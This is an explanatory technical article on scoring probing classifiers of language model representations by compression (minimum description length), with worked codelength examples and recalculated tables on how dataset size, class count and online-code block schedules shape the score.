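# Compression as a score for probing classifiers: how it depends on dataset size and what a value of one means

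## Probing classifiers, labels and codelengths

A probing classifier, or probe, is trained to predict some property of a model's input from the model's internal representations. Researchers use probes mainly on language models, to find out what a model has learned about grammar or meaning without being taught it directly. They usually score a probe by its accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a different score, compression, which depends on the number of bits needed to send someone the correct labels with the probe's help.

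### Representations and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the list of numbers it produces for a word is the word's representation at that layer. ELMo, a 2018 language model used in much of the early probing work, gives each word 1,024 numbers per layer. A trained probe can often predict a word's part of speech from such a list, which nobody can do by eye.

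Part-of-speech tagging is the standard example. The Penn Treebank, a corpus of tagged newspaper text, sorts words into 45 classes. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, print one of its sentences, "Soon she was running the office", with a tag under each word: adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, present participle, determiner, noun. To build a probe, a researcher runs many such sentences through the language model and stores each word's representation with its tag as one labelled example. N is the number of labelled examples and K is the number of classes. In Voita and Titov's tagging experiment, the training set has N = 950,028 and K = 45.

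The probe trained on these pairs may be a single linear map or a small network with one or two hidden layers. Its last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores into K probabilities that add up to one. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, while codelength depends on the probability the probe gave to the correct class.

The language model is frozen while the probe trains, meaning that its weights do not change. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes two separate rounds of training. The original model is first trained on its own task, and after that it only supplies features for the probe. If training on the tags could also adjust the language model's weights, it would change the representations, and a good score would show only that the model can learn parts of speech. With a frozen model, the information the probe uses must already be in the representations.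 However, the probe may have learned the rule that connects this information to the tags, and this possibility causes most of the problems with accuracy as a score. Belinkov also cautions that a successful probe does not establish that the original model uses the property.

### Why accuracy fell short

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score means little without a comparison. By 2020, researchers had tried two comparisons in which a probe should do badly if accuracy measures what a model has learned about language. In both, probes could score almost as well as they did when predicting real linguistic labels from a trained model's representations.

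One comparison replaces the model under study with an untrained encoder, which has the same architecture but random weights (an encoder is the part of a network that turns text into representations). Zhang and Bowman drew each weight at random from between −0.1 and 0.1, froze the network without training it, and trained probes on its output in the usual way. In a milder version, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained bottom layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and replaced all the weights above it with random matrices.

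A network with random weights has learned nothing about how words combine, but its representations still carry information about the input. Different words produce different vectors, and these vectors also retain some information about the neighbouring words. With enough tagged text, a probe can memorise which patterns go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman proposed this explanation and tested it by training probes to identify a neighbouring word. The probes did better with the untrained encoder than with the trained models.

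The other comparison keeps the model and replaces the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) create a control task by drawing a random tag for each distinct word (a word type) and giving that tag to every occurrence of the word (its tokens). For example, "running" might be tagged as a determiner in every sentence. They draw the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so the fake labels have roughly the same mix of classes as the real ones.

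A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word from its representation and memorising the word's tag. Learning the tag for "running" doesn't help it predict the tag for "office". Even a probe that memorises perfectly must guess the tags of words that weren't in its training data. Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed reporting selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the control task as the baseline for probe performance, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to reasoning models by assigning a fixed random label to each position in a chain of reasoning. Belinkov points out that control tasks are harder to apply to properties of whole sentences, because the original design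 tests whether a probe can memorise word types.

Hewitt and Liang also give the general reason why accuracy misleads. As long as a representation preserves the input without loss, a sufficiently powerful probe with sufficient data can learn any task on top of it. Final accuracy doesn't measure how much capacity or data the probe needed. Before Voita and Titov, researchers dealt with this by limiting the probe. Zhang and Bowman reduced its training data, and Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layers. Both methods can separate real learning from memorising, but researchers have to find the right limit by hand, and a setting that suits tagging may not suit another property. Voita and Titov regard both as indirect ways of accounting for the effort behind a given accuracy, and propose measuring that effort directly, in bits.

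### Bits and probabilities

The bit as a unit of information, a word Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey, goes back to Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which measures information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. A switch with two positions stores one bit. Ten such switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint positions and store ten bits, so picking one of 1,024 equally likely messages takes ten bits, the base-2 logarithm of 1,024.

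When some messages are more likely than others, a sender can use fewer bits on average by giving the common ones shorter codewords. *3F1 Information Theory Course* (Sayir, 2014) gives an example with four symbols whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 1, 01, 000 and 001 use an average of 1.75 bits per symbol, compared with 2 for a code that uses two bits for every symbol.

The sender cannot shorten every codeword at once. The receiver has to recognise where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. Once the sender has assigned the codeword 1, every longer string that starts with 1 is out of bounds, which is half of all strings. The codeword 01 rules out a further quarter. In general a codeword of length ℓ uses up a share 2^−ℓ of the supply, and the shares cannot add up to more than one; this is the Kraft inequality. The shortest code on average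 gives each event a share equal to its probability p. Setting 2^−ℓ = p and solving for the length gives

ℓ = −log₂ p.

An event with probability 1/2 thus takes 1 bit, and an event with probability 1/4 takes 2. For p = 0.9 the formula gives 0.152 bits, a fraction that makes sense over a long message even though no single codeword is shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding, which Sayir also describes, turns the entire message into a single number between 0 and 1. It starts with the full interval and, at each event, multiplies the interval's width by the event's probability. After a hundred events of probability 0.9, the width is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027, and singling out an interval of that size takes about 15.2 bits, or 0.152 per event. Rounding to whole bits adds at most one bit for a whole dataset, according to *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018),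 which leaves the rounding out of its sums.

The lower the probability a predictor gives to the correct label, the more bits it takes to encode that label. If a predictor chooses between two classes and always gives its choice a probability of 0.9, the label takes 0.152 bits when the choice is correct and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, because the label then has a probability of only 0.1. If the choice is correct nine times in ten, the average is 0.47 bits per label. If the predictor makes the same choices but gives each a probability of 0.99, its accuracy is still 90 percent, but each mistake takes 6.64 bits and the average rises to 0.68. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) states the general rule that coding with probabilities that differ from the true ones increases the codelength, on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard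 measure of how much two distributions differ. Misplaced confidence therefore increases codelength even when accuracy stays the same.

The same arithmetic applies to a probe and its tags. Suppose a probe reads the representations of the six words in Zhang and Bowman's sentence and gives the correct tags the following probabilities, invented here for illustration.

| Word | Correct tag | Probability from the probe | Cost in bits |
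|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | adverb | 0.9 | 0.152 |
| she | pronoun | 0.9 | 0.152 |
| was | past-tense verb | 0.9 | 0.152 |
| running | present participle | 0.5 | 1 |
| the | determiner | 0.9 | 0.152 |
| office | noun | 0.25 | 2 |

The six tags together cost 3.61 bits. With xᵢ for the representation of the i-th word and yᵢ for its tag, the cost of N labels is

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, N.

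The formula is the cross-entropy loss that classifiers are ordinarily trained to minimise, except that software usually uses natural logarithms and reports an average per example. For the six words in the table, that average would be 0.417. Multiplying it by six and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the 3.61 bits. A researcher can therefore calculate the codelength of a set of labels under a given probe from the probe's loss, without a compression program, and lowering the loss on those labels shortens their code in proportion.

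### Sending the labels

Voita and Titov describe the code in terms of a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, a setup they take from Blier and Ollivier, who used it for image classifiers. Alice has the whole dataset, both representations and labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels, exactly and in order, using as few bits as possible. Nothing is transmitted in the experiments, and the codelengths are theoretical. The setup determines what a codelength counts, and it leaves out the representations because Bob already has them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still uses this setup.

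Suppose for the moment that Alice and Bob have the same trained probe. For each word, both feed it the same representation and get the same 45 tag probabilities. They use these to construct the same code, which gives shorter codewords to more probable tags. Alice sends the codeword for the correct tag, and Bob looks it up. Bob always recovers the true labels, but the message is longer when the probe predicts badly. Any regularity linking the representations to the labels saves bits if the probe has learned it.

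Bob does not actually have the trained probe, because Alice trained it on the labels, which he lacks. The description length is therefore the number of bits needed to encode the labels using the probe, plus the extra bits needed for Bob to obtain the probe, whether Alice sends its weights or Bob learns it as he receives the labels.

To judge whether that total is large or small, Alice needs a price for sending the labels with no learning at all. The simplest scheme ignores the representations and gives every class the same probability, 1/K. Each label then costs −log₂(1/K) = log₂ K bits, and all N of them cost

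N log₂ K.

This is the uniform codelength. Bob needs only the list of classes to decode the message, so no probe has to be sent. With 45 tags, each label takes 5.49 bits. The six-word sentence takes about 33 bits, compared with 3.61 using a probe that Bob already has, and the 950,028 training words take about 5.2 million. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and ten classes, Blier and Ollivier calculate a uniform codelength of 199,000 bits, which they use as a sanity check on every other code.

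The uniform codelength is proportional to the number of examples. It grows much more slowly with the number of classes, since doubling them adds only one bit per label. For a property with two classes, the codelength in bits equals the number of examples.

The compression score is the uniform codelength divided by the probe's description length.

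## How the description length of the labels is computed

The description length has to cover the probe as well as the labels, as random labels show. If 1,000 examples each get one of four classes at random, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰⁰, possible label sequences, but fewer than 2¹⁹⁹⁰ messages shorter than 1,990 bits. Whatever code Alice and Bob choose, fewer than one in a thousand sequences can have a message that short, while the uniform code sends any sequence in 2,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier use this counting argument to prove that no code can noticeably shorten more than a tiny share of random label sequences.

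A network can memorise random labels even though they can't be compressed. Blier and Ollivier cite image classifiers that reached 100 percent accuracy on training images with random labels. If Bob already had such a classifier, Alice could send him the labels using almost no bits. The information would be in the classifier's weights, so a codelength that left out the weights would make random labels look compressible.

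Alice could send the weights first and the labels afterwards, a scheme known as a two-part code. Its total is

L(two-part) = L(weights) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The first term is very large if each weight is stored as an ordinary 32-bit number. Voita and Titov's tagging probe has 1,024 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 45 outputs, which makes 2,069,000 weights. Storing them takes about 66 million bits, nearly thirteen times the uniform codelength of the 950,028 training tags. Methods for shrinking trained networks do not save enough bits to bring the total below the uniform codelength. For MNIST, Blier and Ollivier calculated from published results that the weights of a shrunken network alone still took more than 400,000 bits, twice the uniform codelength.

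Voita and Titov therefore use two codes that need far fewer bits to describe the probe. Alice never sends the probe's weights in the online code, and in the variational code she sends them only as precisely as is needed to encode the labels.

### The online code

Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights, its training procedure, including a rule for when to stop, and how to divide the labels into blocks. Neither has a trained probe yet, so Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Bob decodes it, and both train a probe on these labelled examples. Because they start from the same weights and make the same random choices, their probes are identical. Alice encodes the second block with this probe's probabilities, and Bob decodes it. They then train a new probe on both blocks, use it for the third, and continue until Bob has every label.

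Let the blocks end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = N, and let pₛ be the probe trained on the first tₛ labels. The online codelength is

L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σⱼ log₂ pₛ(yⱼ | xⱼ),

where s runs from 1 to S − 1 and, for each s, j runs over the labels of the next block, from tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁. The first term is the uniform cost of the first block. The double sum is the cross-entropy loss of each probe on the block that follows its training data.

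After the first block, each label's probability comes from a probe that was not trained on that label. Memorising old labels therefore saves bits only if it helps to predict new ones. The fewer examples a probe needs to find the rule, the more labels it can encode in few bits.

The formula does not include the number of weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives this as the reason the online code suits neural networks, whose parameter count is a poor guide to their effective complexity. A large probe produces a longer code than a small one only if it learns more slowly.

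Voita and Titov stop training a standard probe when its loss on a separate development set of 40,117 labelled words no longer improves, and they keep the standard training settings for the online code. Bob would need those labels to stop at the same point, but the formula doesn't count the bits needed to send them. This omission is the same for every representation tested on the same data, so it should matter little when researchers compare layers.

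In an invented example with N = 1,000 labels and K = 4 classes, the blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 labels. The uniform code uses 2 bits per label, and the number of bits per label falls as the probe gets more training data.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe trained on | Bits per label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none (uniform code) | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 1.2 | 120 |
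| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401–1,000 | first 400 | 0.5 | 300 |
| All 1,000 | | 0.78 on average | 780 |

The description length is 780 bits, compared with a uniform codelength of 2,000 bits. Sending the 600 labels in the last block takes only 1.5 times as many bits as sending the first 100.

### The learning cost

Once Bob has all 1,000 labels, he can train a final probe on the complete dataset. Alice never uses this probe to send anything, but suppose it could encode all the labels in 400 bits, or 0.4 bits each. If Bob had had it from the start, Alice would have sent 400 bits instead of 780. The difference of 380 bits is the learning cost.

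If the final probe's 400 bits are spread evenly over the labels, the extra bits used during learning can be broken down by block. Each of the first 100 labels takes 1.6 bits more than it would with the final probe, which adds 160 bits. The next two blocks add 80 bits each, and the last adds 60. On a graph of bits per label against the number of labels sent, these extra bits are the area between the falling curve and the final probe's level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this area to estimate the description length of the final model.

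Voita and Titov also interpret the difference as the part of the code length that describes the probe, and Blier and Ollivier call it the information that the trained weights contain about the data. Although Alice sends only labels, Bob has the trained weights at the end, so the bits he received must have been enough to determine them. Yang and colleagues, who call the difference "prequential regret", prove a related result for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. They use a code that gives shorter descriptions to weights that the training procedure produces more often, and show that the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights.

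The learning cost also depends on how well the final probe fits the labels it trained on. If the final probe in the example had memorised them and needed only 20 bits to encode them, the learning cost would be 760 bits, even though Alice's messages would be the same. Yang and colleagues describe a related measure, excess description length, that subtracts the loss on a separate test set, where memorising does not help. The description length does not have this problem because it is computed without the final probe.

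### Block schedules

In the purest form of the online code, Alice and Bob would train a new probe after every label. That would take almost a million probes for Voita and Titov's tagging data, but Voita and Titov train only ten. Their first block ends at 0.1 percent of the data, and each later block ends at about twice the percentage of the one before, with the last two ending at 50 and 100 percent. Blier and Ollivier had also doubled the amount of data each time, but they started from a fixed number of examples, which was 8 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes.

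Later researchers chose other schedules. For example, *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) uses a linear probe to predict gender from a language model's representations. The first block ends at 2 percent of the data and the next four end at 3, 4.4, 6.5 and 9.5 percent, so the training data grows by about half each time.

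Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) also use the online code in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, which tests explanations that mark the input words that mattered most to a language model's answer. They train a classifier to predict, from the importance scores of the highlighted words, whether the model answered from a supplied text or from memory. They first train it on 10 percent of the data and then update it after every ten examples. They do not specify how they count the bits for the labels in that first 10 percent.

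| Schedule | First block ends at | Growth after that | Data behind the probe for the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and Titov | 0.1% | doubles | 50% |
| Orgad and colleagues | 2% | by about half | 67.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 10% | ten examples at a time | nearly all |

A coarser schedule usually makes the description length larger, because more labels are encoded with a probe trained on fewer examples. In the example with 1,000 labels, suppose Alice and Bob skip the first boundary and send 200 labels with the uniform code. The second hundred labels then take 200 bits instead of 120, and the total rises from 780 to 860. If they keep the boundary at 100 but train no further probes after it, the remaining 900 labels take 1.2 bits each and the total is 1,280. The final probe still needs 400 bits, so the bits attributable to learning rise from 380 to 880, although the representations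 and labels are unchanged.

The first block can have a much larger effect with real data. Voita and Titov's first block, 0.1 percent of the tags, takes about 5,200 bits. If they had started with 2 percent, as Orgad and colleagues did, it would have taken 104 kilobits (thousands of bits), more than the 96 kilobits they needed for the whole training set with ELMo's first layer above the word vectors. A larger first block also limits how high the compression score can go.

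The three schedules have no simple ranking from fine to coarse. Voita and Titov start training the probe very early, but they encode half the labels with a probe trained on the other half. Orgad and colleagues use the uniform code for a share of the data twenty times as large, then encode the last block with a better-trained probe. Which schedule gives the shorter description length depends on whether the probe learns mostly from the first few hundred examples or keeps improving to the end. Compression scores from different schedules are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same property and the same number of labels.

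Starting earlier can also increase the description length, because a large network trained on a handful of examples may be confidently wrong about the next ones, and encoding their labels then takes more bits than the uniform code. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best network did worse than the uniform code on roughly the first thousand labels, and its running total fell below the uniform codelength only after 5,000. They reduced the problem by letting Alice choose the best available network for each block, including the uniform guesser, and tell Bob which one she had used. Telling him added very few bits, and the description length fell from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. Choosing among copies of a single network stopped at different points in training worked almost as well, at 34.9 kilobits.

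Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, compared retraining a network from scratch for each block with training one network continuously on small batches while regularly revisiting old examples. On four image datasets, the continuously trained network gave the shorter description length for almost every amount of computation. The exception was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where retraining from scratch gave the shorter description length when the amount of computation was very large. They suspect this reflects a known weakness of continued training, which is that a network trained first on part of the data may generalise worse than one trained from scratch on all of it.

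Bornschein and colleagues' best result for CIFAR-10, converted to bits, is about 32 kilobits, compared with Blier and Ollivier's 45.3 without switching. A better training procedure thus shortened the description of the same labels by almost a third. Only part of the improvement comes from the schedule, since Bornschein and colleagues also changed the network and adjusted how confident its predictions were. An online codelength is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe the labels, and it depends on the researcher's training choices as well as the data. These results are for full image classifiers, and a small probe on ready-made representations may behave differently.

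The description length also depends on the order of the labels, because an unusual example's label takes more bits to encode if it comes before the probe has learned from similar ones. Sun and colleagues therefore repeat the entire procedure on ten random reshuffles and average the results.

### The variational code

The variational code includes the probe's weights in the description length, but Alice doesn't have to send them at full precision. The less precisely a weight needs to be set, the fewer bits it takes. Suppose she and Bob agree that a certain weight lies between −1 and 1, and divide that range into 1,024 equal steps. Naming one step takes 10 bits. If the probe predicts the labels equally well with any value in one particular quarter of the range, Alice only needs to tell Bob which quarter, which takes 2 bits. If the weight makes no difference to the predictions, its value can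 be picked at random and she sends nothing.

Usually the acceptable values do not form a tidy quarter, and some are better than others. Alice therefore describes each weight with a probability distribution. Before seeing any labels, she and Bob agree on a distribution α, the prior, over the possible weights. Training produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for those that need not be. The codelength is

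L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)],

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over weights drawn from β. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which here gives the price of the weights in bits. In the example, α is spread evenly over 1,024 steps and β over 256 of them, so the divergence is log₂(1,024/256) = 2 bits. The second term is the expected cost of the labels.

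The formal justification is the "bits-back" argument. Alice uses 8 bits of an unrelated message to pick one of the 256 acceptable steps, then sends the full 10-bit description of that step. Once Bob has the weights and the labels, he can repeat the training, find β, and work out which 8 bits determined her choice. Because he recovers those 8 bits from the 10 she sent, the weight's net description length is 2 bits.

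Training the probe minimises the sum of both terms. Narrowing β for a weight increases the first term, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of bits needed to encode the labels by at least as much. Otherwise, training widens β back towards α until the weight adds almost nothing to the first term.

Voita and Titov's method also prunes the probe. It comes from a 2017 paper by Louizos, Ullrich and Welling and uses a prior that favours weights at zero. If describing a unit's connections takes more bits than they save in encoding the labels, their weights shrink towards zero, and the researcher can delete the unit with little effect on the predictions. On ELMo's first layer above the word vectors, the tagging probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and finished with 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units. That leaves about 40,000 weights, 2 percent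 of the original number. Its accuracy was 97.7 percent, slightly above the standard probe's 97.5. For the control task on the same representations, the pruned probe kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, or about 307,000 weights.

Hewitt and Liang had to choose the size of their probes by hand. With the variational code, training prunes the probe to a suitable size, but the researcher has to replace the ordinary probe with one that learns distributions over its weights, and train it for longer. Voita and Titov ran 200 passes through the data to give the pruning time to work.

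### Disagreement over the variational code

Blier and Ollivier found that the variational code was longer than the online code on images, even though training minimises the variational codelength directly. On CIFAR-10, with a uniform codelength of 166 kilobits, their best variational code took 89.0 kilobits and their online code 45.3. They divide these codelengths by the uniform codelength and report "compression ratios" of 0.54 and 0.27, so their ratio is the inverse of Voita and Titov's score. The gap was proportionally wider on MNIST, where the online code took 4.1 kilobits and the paper gives the variational figure as 22.2 in one table and 24.1 elsewhere.

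The variational code was also shortest with small networks that classified poorly. The network that gave the shortest variational code for CIFAR-10 labelled fewer than 67 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 93 percent for the network that gave the shortest online code.

Classical theory gave no reason to expect such a difference. For simple, well-behaved statistical models, the two-part, online and exact Bayesian codes all approach the same length as N grows, with a learning cost proportional to the logarithm of N. Deep networks violate the assumptions behind this result. Blier and Ollivier suggest several possible causes of the gap. A variational codelength exceeds the exact Bayesian one whenever β differs from the ideal distribution over the weights given the data. Training may fail to find the best available β, or the family of distributions they allowed, in which each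 weight independently follows a bell curve, may be too simple to contain a good one. The exact Bayesian code, which nobody can compute for such networks, may also be longer than the online code. They doubt that the prior caused the gap, since several priors gave similar results.

Two years later, Voita and Titov found no such gap. For real part-of-speech tags, the variational code took 163, 85 and 103 kilobits on ELMo's three layers, and the online code took 173, 96 and 115. The layers ranked in the same order under both codes, and the variational code was slightly shorter for every layer. Voita and Titov call the agreement "rather surprising" and speculate that Blier and Ollivier's poor results came from their particular variational method.

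That explanation is plausible because a prior that favours zeros lets most of a large probe's weights be encoded in very few bits. But it is untested, because the two experiments differ in more than the method. Blier and Ollivier's networks had to learn to recognise objects from pixels, whereas Voita and Titov's probes started with representations from a language model that had already learned most of the useful features. Running the newer method on CIFAR-10, or the older one on ELMo, would show whether the method or the task explains the difference, but neither paper does this.

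Later work has not settled the question. Bornschein and colleagues argue that variational codelengths depend heavily on how well β approximates the ideal distribution, which is known to be hard to estimate for modern networks, but they did not test a variational code. Sun and colleagues repeat that variational codelengths are often too long, but they rely on Blier and Ollivier's results. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) uses codelengths to work out which of two variables causes the other. It uses the variational code because that code makes the complexity of the model explicit and does not depend on the order of the data.

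Voita and Titov let the researcher choose between the variational code, which is useful for inspecting the pruned probe, and the online code, which is easier to implement. Orgad et al. and Sun et al. both chose the online code.

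## The compression ratio and its range

With L for the description length, the compression score is

C = N log₂ K / L.

Astrach and Pinter (2025) give the formula in this form in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*. They use it to compare how well small models trained on word inflection represent the features of speech sounds in seven languages. In the invented dataset of 1,000 labels and four classes, the uniform codelength is 2,000 bits and the description length is 780 bits, so the score is 2000/780 = 2.56.

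Dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by N gives a second form,

C = log₂ K / (L/N),

in which L/N is the number of bits per label. For the same dataset, this is 2/0.78, which is again 2.56. N no longer appears on its own, although the number of bits per label may still depend on it.

The unit cancels as long as both codelengths use the same one. A researcher who adds up losses in natural logarithms for L but calculates the uniform codelength in bits gets a score 1.44 times the correct value.

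### Recalculating published scores

Voita and Titov report codelengths and scores but not the uniform codelengths, which can be calculated as N log₂ K. For the 950,028 Penn Treebank tags in 45 classes, this is about 5,217,400 bits, or 5,217 kilobits if a kilobit is 1,000 bits and 5,095 if it is 1,024. The two middle columns below are recalculations and do not appear in the paper. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors, and layers 1 and 2 are the layers above it.

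| ELMo layer | Online codelength (kilobits) | Score if a kilobit is 1,000 bits | Score if a kilobit is 1,024 bits | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 173 | 30.2 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| 1 | 96 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 53.06 |
| 2 | 115 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.3 |

The published scores can be reproduced only if a kilobit is 1,024 bits. With kilobits of 1,000 bits, any codelength that rounds to 96 would score at least 54.1, so rounding cannot explain the difference from the published score. The description length for layer 1 is therefore about 98,300 bits, or 0.10 bits per tag, compared with 5.49 for the uniform code.

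### The number of classes

At a given number of bits per label, a property with more classes gets a higher score. If a probe needs 0.25 bits per label, the score is 4 for two classes, 16.7 for 18, and 22 for 45. Each doubling of the number of classes adds one bit to the numerator, which raises the score by 4 in this case.

Voita and Titov's results for seven properties show how much this matters. In their coreference task, the probe predicts whether two phrases, such as "the followers" and "they", refer to the same thing. In the entity task, it sorts names into 18 types, such as location for "Wind Cave". The other tasks cover parts of speech (in a larger corpus with 48 tags), types of phrase, grammatical links between words, phrases' roles in relation to a verb, and relations between pairs of nouns. The table gives the online results for layer 1, in increasing order of bits per label. The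 bits per label and the recalculated scores come from the published N, K and codelengths.

| Property | N | K | Bits per label | Recalculated score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2,070,382 | 48 | 0.09 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Entity type | 128,738 | 18 | 0.21 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Coreference | 207,830 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Phrase type | 1,851,590 | 30 | 0.32 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
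| Role relative to a verb | 598,983 | 66 | 0.36 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Grammatical link | 203,919 | 49 | 0.37 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Relation between nouns | 6,851 | 19 | 1.32 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The small mismatch for entity types comes from rounding. The paper gives the codelength as 27 kilobits, and an unrounded value of 26.5 would give a score of 19.8.

Coreference and entity labels take nearly the same number of bits per label, 0.25 and 0.21, and the probes' accuracies are also close, at 92.9 and 95.0 percent. Yet the entity score is about five times as high. Nearly all of this difference comes from K, because log₂ K is 4.17 for the 18 entity classes and 1 for the two coreference classes. The difference in bits per label accounts for a further factor of about 1.2. Labels for relations between nouns take more than five times as many bits as coreference labels, but their score is only slightly lower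 because they have 19 classes.

Counting K in this way can be justified. Someone who knows only that there are 18 equally likely entity types lacks 4.17 bits about each label, and the probe reduces this to 0.21 bits. For coreference, the initial uncertainty is only one bit, and a quarter of it remains after probing. The score therefore measures the remaining uncertainty relative to a starting point that differs between properties. That starting point is also calculated as if all 18 types were equally common, whether or not they are. Comparisons of two layers or two models on the same labels are unaffected, because K is the same for both.

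*MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compares scores across properties directly. It probes retrievers, models that find documents relevant to a query, for the gender and occupation of the person a document describes. It divides the gender score by the occupation score and treats a high ratio as a warning that a model may use gender as a shortcut. The data has two gender classes and 28 occupation classes. Since log₂ 28 is 4.81, equal scores would mean that an occupation label takes 4.81 times as many bits as a gender label, so a ratio of one has no special meaning. However, the paper mainly compares the retrievers' ratio with that of the language models they were built from. The factor of 4.81 is the same in both, so it does not affect the finding that the retrievers have the lower ratio.

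### Classes that never occur

K is the number of classes the researcher counts, which may include classes missing from the data. Suppose the list for the invented dataset has a fifth class that none of the 1,000 labels belongs to. Each label now takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits under the uniform code, so the uniform codelength rises from 2,000 to 2,322 bits. The first 100 labels also take more bits, 232 instead of 200. The other 900 labels still take 580 bits if the probe, which has no examples of the fifth class to train on, gives that class almost no probability. The score rises from 2.56 to 2,322/812 = 2.86, although the representations and the labels have not changed.

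The effect is largest when K is small. Going from two classes to three raises the uniform codelength by 58 percent, while going from 45 to 48 raises it by less than 2 percent. Astrach and Pinter set K = 3 for every sound feature, because a feature can be present in a sound, absent from it, or not applicable to it. If a feature applies to every sound in a language, only two of the three values occur there, and its score can be up to 58 percent higher than it would be with K = 2. Some differences in score between features or languages could therefore reflect which values occur, and to compare the scores safely, one would have to count K separately for each feature in each language.

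A class with very few examples has nearly the same effect as an empty one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found about 180 non-binary gender labels among 6 million in a collection of Wikipedia pages, and they removed these examples because such a small class can distort the score. By a rough calculation, counting the class would add about 3.5 million bits to the uniform codelength, while a probe that gave the class its true frequency would need only about 15 bits for each of its labels, or 2,700 bits in total. Removing the class makes the score easier to interpret, but the probe then measures nothing about the people in it.

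### The upper limit

The online code puts a limit on the score. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code, which takes t₁ log₂ K bits no matter how well the probe does later. Even if the probe predicted every later label with certainty, so that these labels took no bits at all, the score would be

C_max = N log₂ K / (t₁ log₂ K) = N / t₁.

K cancels, so the limit depends only on the share of the data in the first block. The limit is 10 in the invented example, 1,000 for Voita and Titov's first block of 0.1 percent, and 50 for Orgad and colleagues' first block of 2 percent.

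*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) gives the range as 1 ≤ C ≤ C*, where C* is the score of a perfect model. For the online code, C* is N/t₁. C can fall below one, because a confidently wrong probe can need more bits than the uniform code.

A score can be far below the limit and still be affected by it. Let f be the first block's share of the data, and let r be the average cost of the later labels as a fraction of log₂ K. Then

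C = 1 / (f + (1 − f) r).

The next table applies this formula to the two first blocks, assuming that the later labels cost the same on average under both schedules.

| Average cost of later labels, as a share of log₂ K | Score with a first block of 0.1% | Score with a first block of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| 2% | 47.7 | 25.3 |
| 1% | 91.0 | 33.6 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 47.7 |

The size of the first block makes little difference to the score when the later labels take many bits to encode, but when they take few, a large first block hides most of any improvement. Halving the code length of the later labels from 2 to 1 percent of the uniform code length nearly doubles the score with the small first block, but raises it by only a third with the large one.

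The ratio C/C_max is the share of the description length that Alice uses for the first block. For Voita and Titov's score of 53.06, this share is about 5 percent. Orgad and colleagues report a score of 10.12 for gender in a pretrained language model, for which the share is about 20 percent. The first block takes the same number of bits for every representation they test on the same data, so it reduces the differences between high scores more than those between low ones.

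The variational code has no first block. Its score is limited instead by the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

### What a difference in scores means

The probe saves N log₂ K − L bits compared with the uniform code. As a share of the uniform codelength, the saving is

1 − 1/C.

| Score | Share of bits saved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |
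| 100 | 99% |

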